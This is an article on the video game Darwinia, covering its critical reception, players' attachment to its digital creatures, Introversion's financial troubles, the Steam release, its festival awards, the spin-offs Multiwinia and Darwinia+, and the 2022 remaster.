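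People disagreed about the controls. VideoGamer's reviewer liked the idea of drawing gestures but found that the more complicated ones failed when they were needed in a hurry. Players also couldn't change the keyboard shortcuts, such as Ctrl-C to shut down a program. GameSpot's reviewer thought the gestures were worth learning because they kept menus off the screen. The programmer Jeff Atwood called the interface "outstanding" in *Darwinia*, a post on his blog Coding Horror. Some of the disagreement reflects differences between versions of the game. GameRevolution and Keiser reviewed the American boxed edition of June 2006, which used icons by default. Keiser thought the icons made the game faster but also much easier.

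GameRevolution's reviewer found Darwinia "undeniably easy" because a player who keeps sending Squads will eventually win, while VideoGamer's reviewer had to replay the second level several times. Both can be right, because players never run out of Squads but can run out of the souls they need to make enough Darwinians to finish the level. VideoGamer's reviewer needed 200 Darwinians. Altered Gamer's guide to the console edition gives the target as 50, so Introversion seems to have lowered the target.

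Several reviewers also complained that units couldn't find their way around. GameRevolution's reviewer saw Squads catch on invisible barriers and Darwinians ignore their Officers, and joked that the virus must have destroyed their intelligence. Delay deliberately gave the Darwinians some flaws, but players can't tell those from bugs. Keiser found that a Squad in the right place could sometimes walk underwater to another island and skip most of a battle, and wondered whether Introversion had intended it.

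### "Souls in your computer"

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction compares Darwinia to "Microcosmic God" and calls the game's storyline weak, but says the Darwinians' simple personalities make players strongly concerned for them. GameSpot's reviewer similarly thought the story seemed minimal, yet felt "a certain fondness for the tiny green blips".

Reviewers responded to the game's creatures even though they express very little. GameSpot's reviewer wrote that the squeals of dying creatures are about the only emotion anything in the game expresses, but found it "oddly entrancing" to watch a cloud of souls rise slowly after a battle. The A.V. Club's reviewer, who gave the game an A−, wrote that the Darwinians have no faces or gestures, "yet they seem quirky, curious, and ultimately indomitable", and that anyone who plays for long enough will believe "there are souls in your computer".

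The lack of detail may even help, because players imagine the rest. *Have You Played... Darwinia*, a later Rock Paper Shotgun recommendation, describes these "hapless pixel people" as seeming more alive than any highly detailed space marine. Its writer felt compelled to protect them, whereas most strategy games make players want to destroy things.

Players also have a less sentimental reason to protect Darwinians, because they need them. VideoGamer's reviewer couldn't help worrying about "the little guys", but had just described them as the closest thing the game has to resources. A player who has to deliver 200 Darwinians will worry about losing them whether or not they are fond of them. People who still missed the Darwinians after finishing the game are better evidence of attachment. Electron Dance's writer waited years for another single-player game about them and wrote a kind of eulogy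 when it became clear there wouldn't be one.

GameRevolution's reviewer thought it "painfully ironic" that a game about the value of artificial life lets the player replace dead units without limit. This is less of a contradiction within the story, because those units have no souls. Still, the player gives most orders to Squads and constantly watches them die, and a Squad looks about as alive as a Darwinian.

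Other critics compared the Darwinians to animals kept for amusement, a view very different from Dr Sepulveda's. GamesRadar's reviewer called the park a "digital zoo". The editors of PC Gamer's American edition, who gave the game a 2005 award for creativity, described it as "part Sea Monkeys", after the brine shrimp that children raise from packets of eggs.

Atwood wrote that he "actually began to care about Dr. Sepulveda" and his tiny world, and there is no reason to doubt him or the others. But they were critics and enthusiasts who chose to write about the game, so their reactions show only that some people became attached to the Darwinians, not how most players felt. None of them said the game changed their view of real artificial intelligence, and their reviews are not evidence that it affected the wider debate about AI.

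### A "journalist hit"

Introversion was short of money before the game came out. Strategy First, which published *Uplink* in the United States, filed for bankruptcy protection while owing the studio money. Mark Morris, Introversion's managing director, said in *Becoming Introverted*, a 2006 GamesIndustry.biz interview, that this money would have lasted until *Darwinia* was finished. Instead the directors spent most of a year on state benefits. Delay told Rossignol that the studio went nine months with "zero income" because the game took so long.

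The release in March 2005 didn't solve the problem, and members of the studio later gave different reasons. In bit-tech's *The Curse of Darwinia* (2009), the director Thomas Arundel blamed a botched launch in shops, where Introversion had set the price too high. Delay blamed the first demo, which had no tutorial, a serious omission in a game with such unusual controls.

Vicky Arundel, Thomas's sister and the studio's marketing manager, thought that nobody could explain what the game was. In *Marketing for Darwinia+*, she recalls calling it an "action-arcade shoot-em-up based in a retro-virtual, fractal landscape", which she admits would put most people off. Screenshots won awards for their artistry but didn't help much either, because battles looked like chaos to anyone who hadn't played.

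The studio also tried to advertise to pirates. It released a fake pirate copy, presented as the full game, that contained only two levels. After those levels, players saw a message saying they had ripped off a small independent developer. A huge number of people downloaded the copy, but Delay said the studio would never know whether the advertising worked.

Sales finally took off on 14 December 2005, when *Darwinia* appeared on Steam, the online shop run by the American game company Valve. According to Thomas Arundel, it was only the second game there that Valve hadn't made. Introversion had been selling games from its own website, and Morris said that Steam "just dwarfed" those sales. Electron Dance's writer first heard of the game through Valve fan sites, which reported anything new on Steam. The Steam release also came with a better demo, and Introversion had added the icons three months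 earlier, so Steam may not explain the whole increase.

In March 2006 the game won three prizes at the Independent Games Festival in San Jose: the Seumas McNally Grand Prize, Technical Excellence and Innovation in Visual Art. The team came in black tie, with money clips full of $50 notes from a cash machine, in the hope of looking too rich to accept a bad deal. Morris told the audience that Introversion had never taken money from publishers because it didn't want them "fucking up our game", and got a standing ovation. Thomas Arundel later admitted that no publisher had offered any. (Morris put the audience at 2,000 people. By 2009 Arundel remembered 5,000.)

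Delay told Rossignol that *Darwinia* was a "journalist hit", with plenty of interest from the press but no real buzz among players. Thomas Arundel wrote that, despite being sold on Steam, it had been the studio's worst-selling game before *Multiwinia*. PC Gamer later called it a "runaway success", which fits its reviews and awards much better than its sales.

Introversion doesn't seem to have published a sales figure for *Darwinia* alone. The closest figure is in *Introversion's Mark Morris*, a 2010 GamesIndustry.biz interview where Morris said that Steam sales of all the studio's games had totalled more than $2.5 million. Introversion's share was almost exactly £1 million.

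### *Multiwinia* and *Darwinia+*

On the night of the awards, the team met people from Microsoft who wanted *Darwinia* for Xbox Live Arcade, the download shop for the Xbox 360. Microsoft insisted on a multiplayer mode. The team tried and failed to fit one into *Darwinia*, so the mode became a separate game, *Multiwinia*. Introversion planned to sell the two games together on the Xbox as *Darwinia+*, but this took so long that the company needed money in the meantime, so it released *Multiwinia* by itself on PC in September 2008.

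Thomas Arundel had built a sales counter for the office from second-hand parts bought on eBay. On launch night it showed so few sales that the team checked the connections. Delay recalls that "even then that very night we knew it was bad", in a passage that Electron Dance quotes.

Many customers took *Multiwinia* for an add-on. Thomas Arundel thought this was partly the studio's fault, because Introversion had always said it didn't make sequels and refused to use the word. Electron Dance's writer wanted more of the story and never bought it. The game itself may not have been the problem, since Francis wrote in *Multiwinia Mathematics* that people who played its demo were more likely to buy the game than people who tried any other Introversion demo, but that alarmingly few people tried it.

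Delay then published a blog post called "Save Multiwinia", asking people to play the demo. It spread quickly and fed rumours that the studio was about to close. In bit-tech's *The Challenger Introversion* (2009), Vicky Arundel recalls critics who thought the team were behaving like "whiny, spoilt brats".

Morris called the launch "a kind of heart attack" in bit-tech's *Kicked Out Of The Bedroom* (2009). He admitted that in about seven years the studio had never forecast a game's profit or loss, and had assumed that the next one would make everybody rich. *Defcon*, its 2006 game about nuclear war, had sold well enough to hide the problem.

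Meanwhile, Microsoft kept rejecting the Xbox version, partly because *Darwinia* had no help or tutorial, which had also been the problem with the 2005 demo. Introversion eventually accepted most of the criticism, and Morris thought it made the finished game far better. But the studio went into debt to pay for the staff and equipment the extra work required.

*Darwinia+* came out in February 2010 to good reviews, including an A− from GameRevolution. Morris had guessed in 2009 that a game on Xbox Live Arcade would probably sell between 10,000 and 250,000 copies. According to Wireframe, Introversion needed to sell 30,000 to pay its debts, but fell short. Morris suspected that the price, 1,200 Microsoft points or about $15, was too high for such a strange game, though a later cut to 800 points made little difference. He also wondered whether *Darwinia* was too old by then. Rock Paper Shotgun's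 writer, by contrast, suspected that the original had been ahead of its time.

The studio dismissed its staff and closed its London office, and the four directors went back to working from their bedrooms. Electron Dance reports that Delay and Morris began applying for other jobs. Most of Introversion's creditors agreed to forgive part of the debt. Later in 2010, a Steam promotion for *Defcon*, which the directors had sought, brought in about $250,000. The following year, a pay-what-you-want bundle of *Darwinia*, *Multiwinia* and *Defcon* earned the studio £100,000.

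### Sick of the Darwinians

Introversion said goodbye to the Darwinians by making what Electron Dance's writer called "Darwinian torture porn". This was probably the studio's video *This is the End...of Darwinia*, which the games database RAWG dates to 8 February 2012. The joke suggests that the people who made the Darwinians didn't think they could suffer. Electron Dance's writer gives no sign of thinking so either, but still found the loss of "these little green flatland men" sad.

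Around the same time, Delay and Morris explained to PC Gamer why they had kept returning to *Darwinia*. Counting from the first prototypes in 2002, they had worked on versions of the game for most of ten years. "To say that we were sick of it is an understatement", Delay said. Morris thought they had continued partly because so many people asked for new versions after the festival prizes. Returning to a game that people already liked had also seemed like "a safe bet", although two of these versions had nearly put the company out of business.

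The studio's next game, *Prison Architect*, sold more than two million copies, and the studio no longer needed income from its games about the Darwinians to pay its debts. It had kept a Darwinian as its company logo throughout.

In April 2022, seventeen years after *Darwinia* came out, Introversion released a remaster called the "10,000th Anniversary Edition". Sims reports in *Indie classic Darwinia receives major overhaul for "10,000th anniversary"* that the studio completely rewrote the graphics engine and adapted the game for newer computers and Valve's handheld, the Steam Deck. Anyone who already owned the game on Steam or GOG, another online shop, got the new version free, and for a few days everyone else could buy it for $2. The gestures annoyed many players in 2005, but Steam's store page now advertises them as "a fresh twist".

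Sims mentions no new chapter of the story, so Electron Dance's writer is presumably still waiting for one. But Delay and Morris no longer seem to resent the game. Introversion released a video of the two, titled "Mark and Chris Love-in", on the day the remaster came out.
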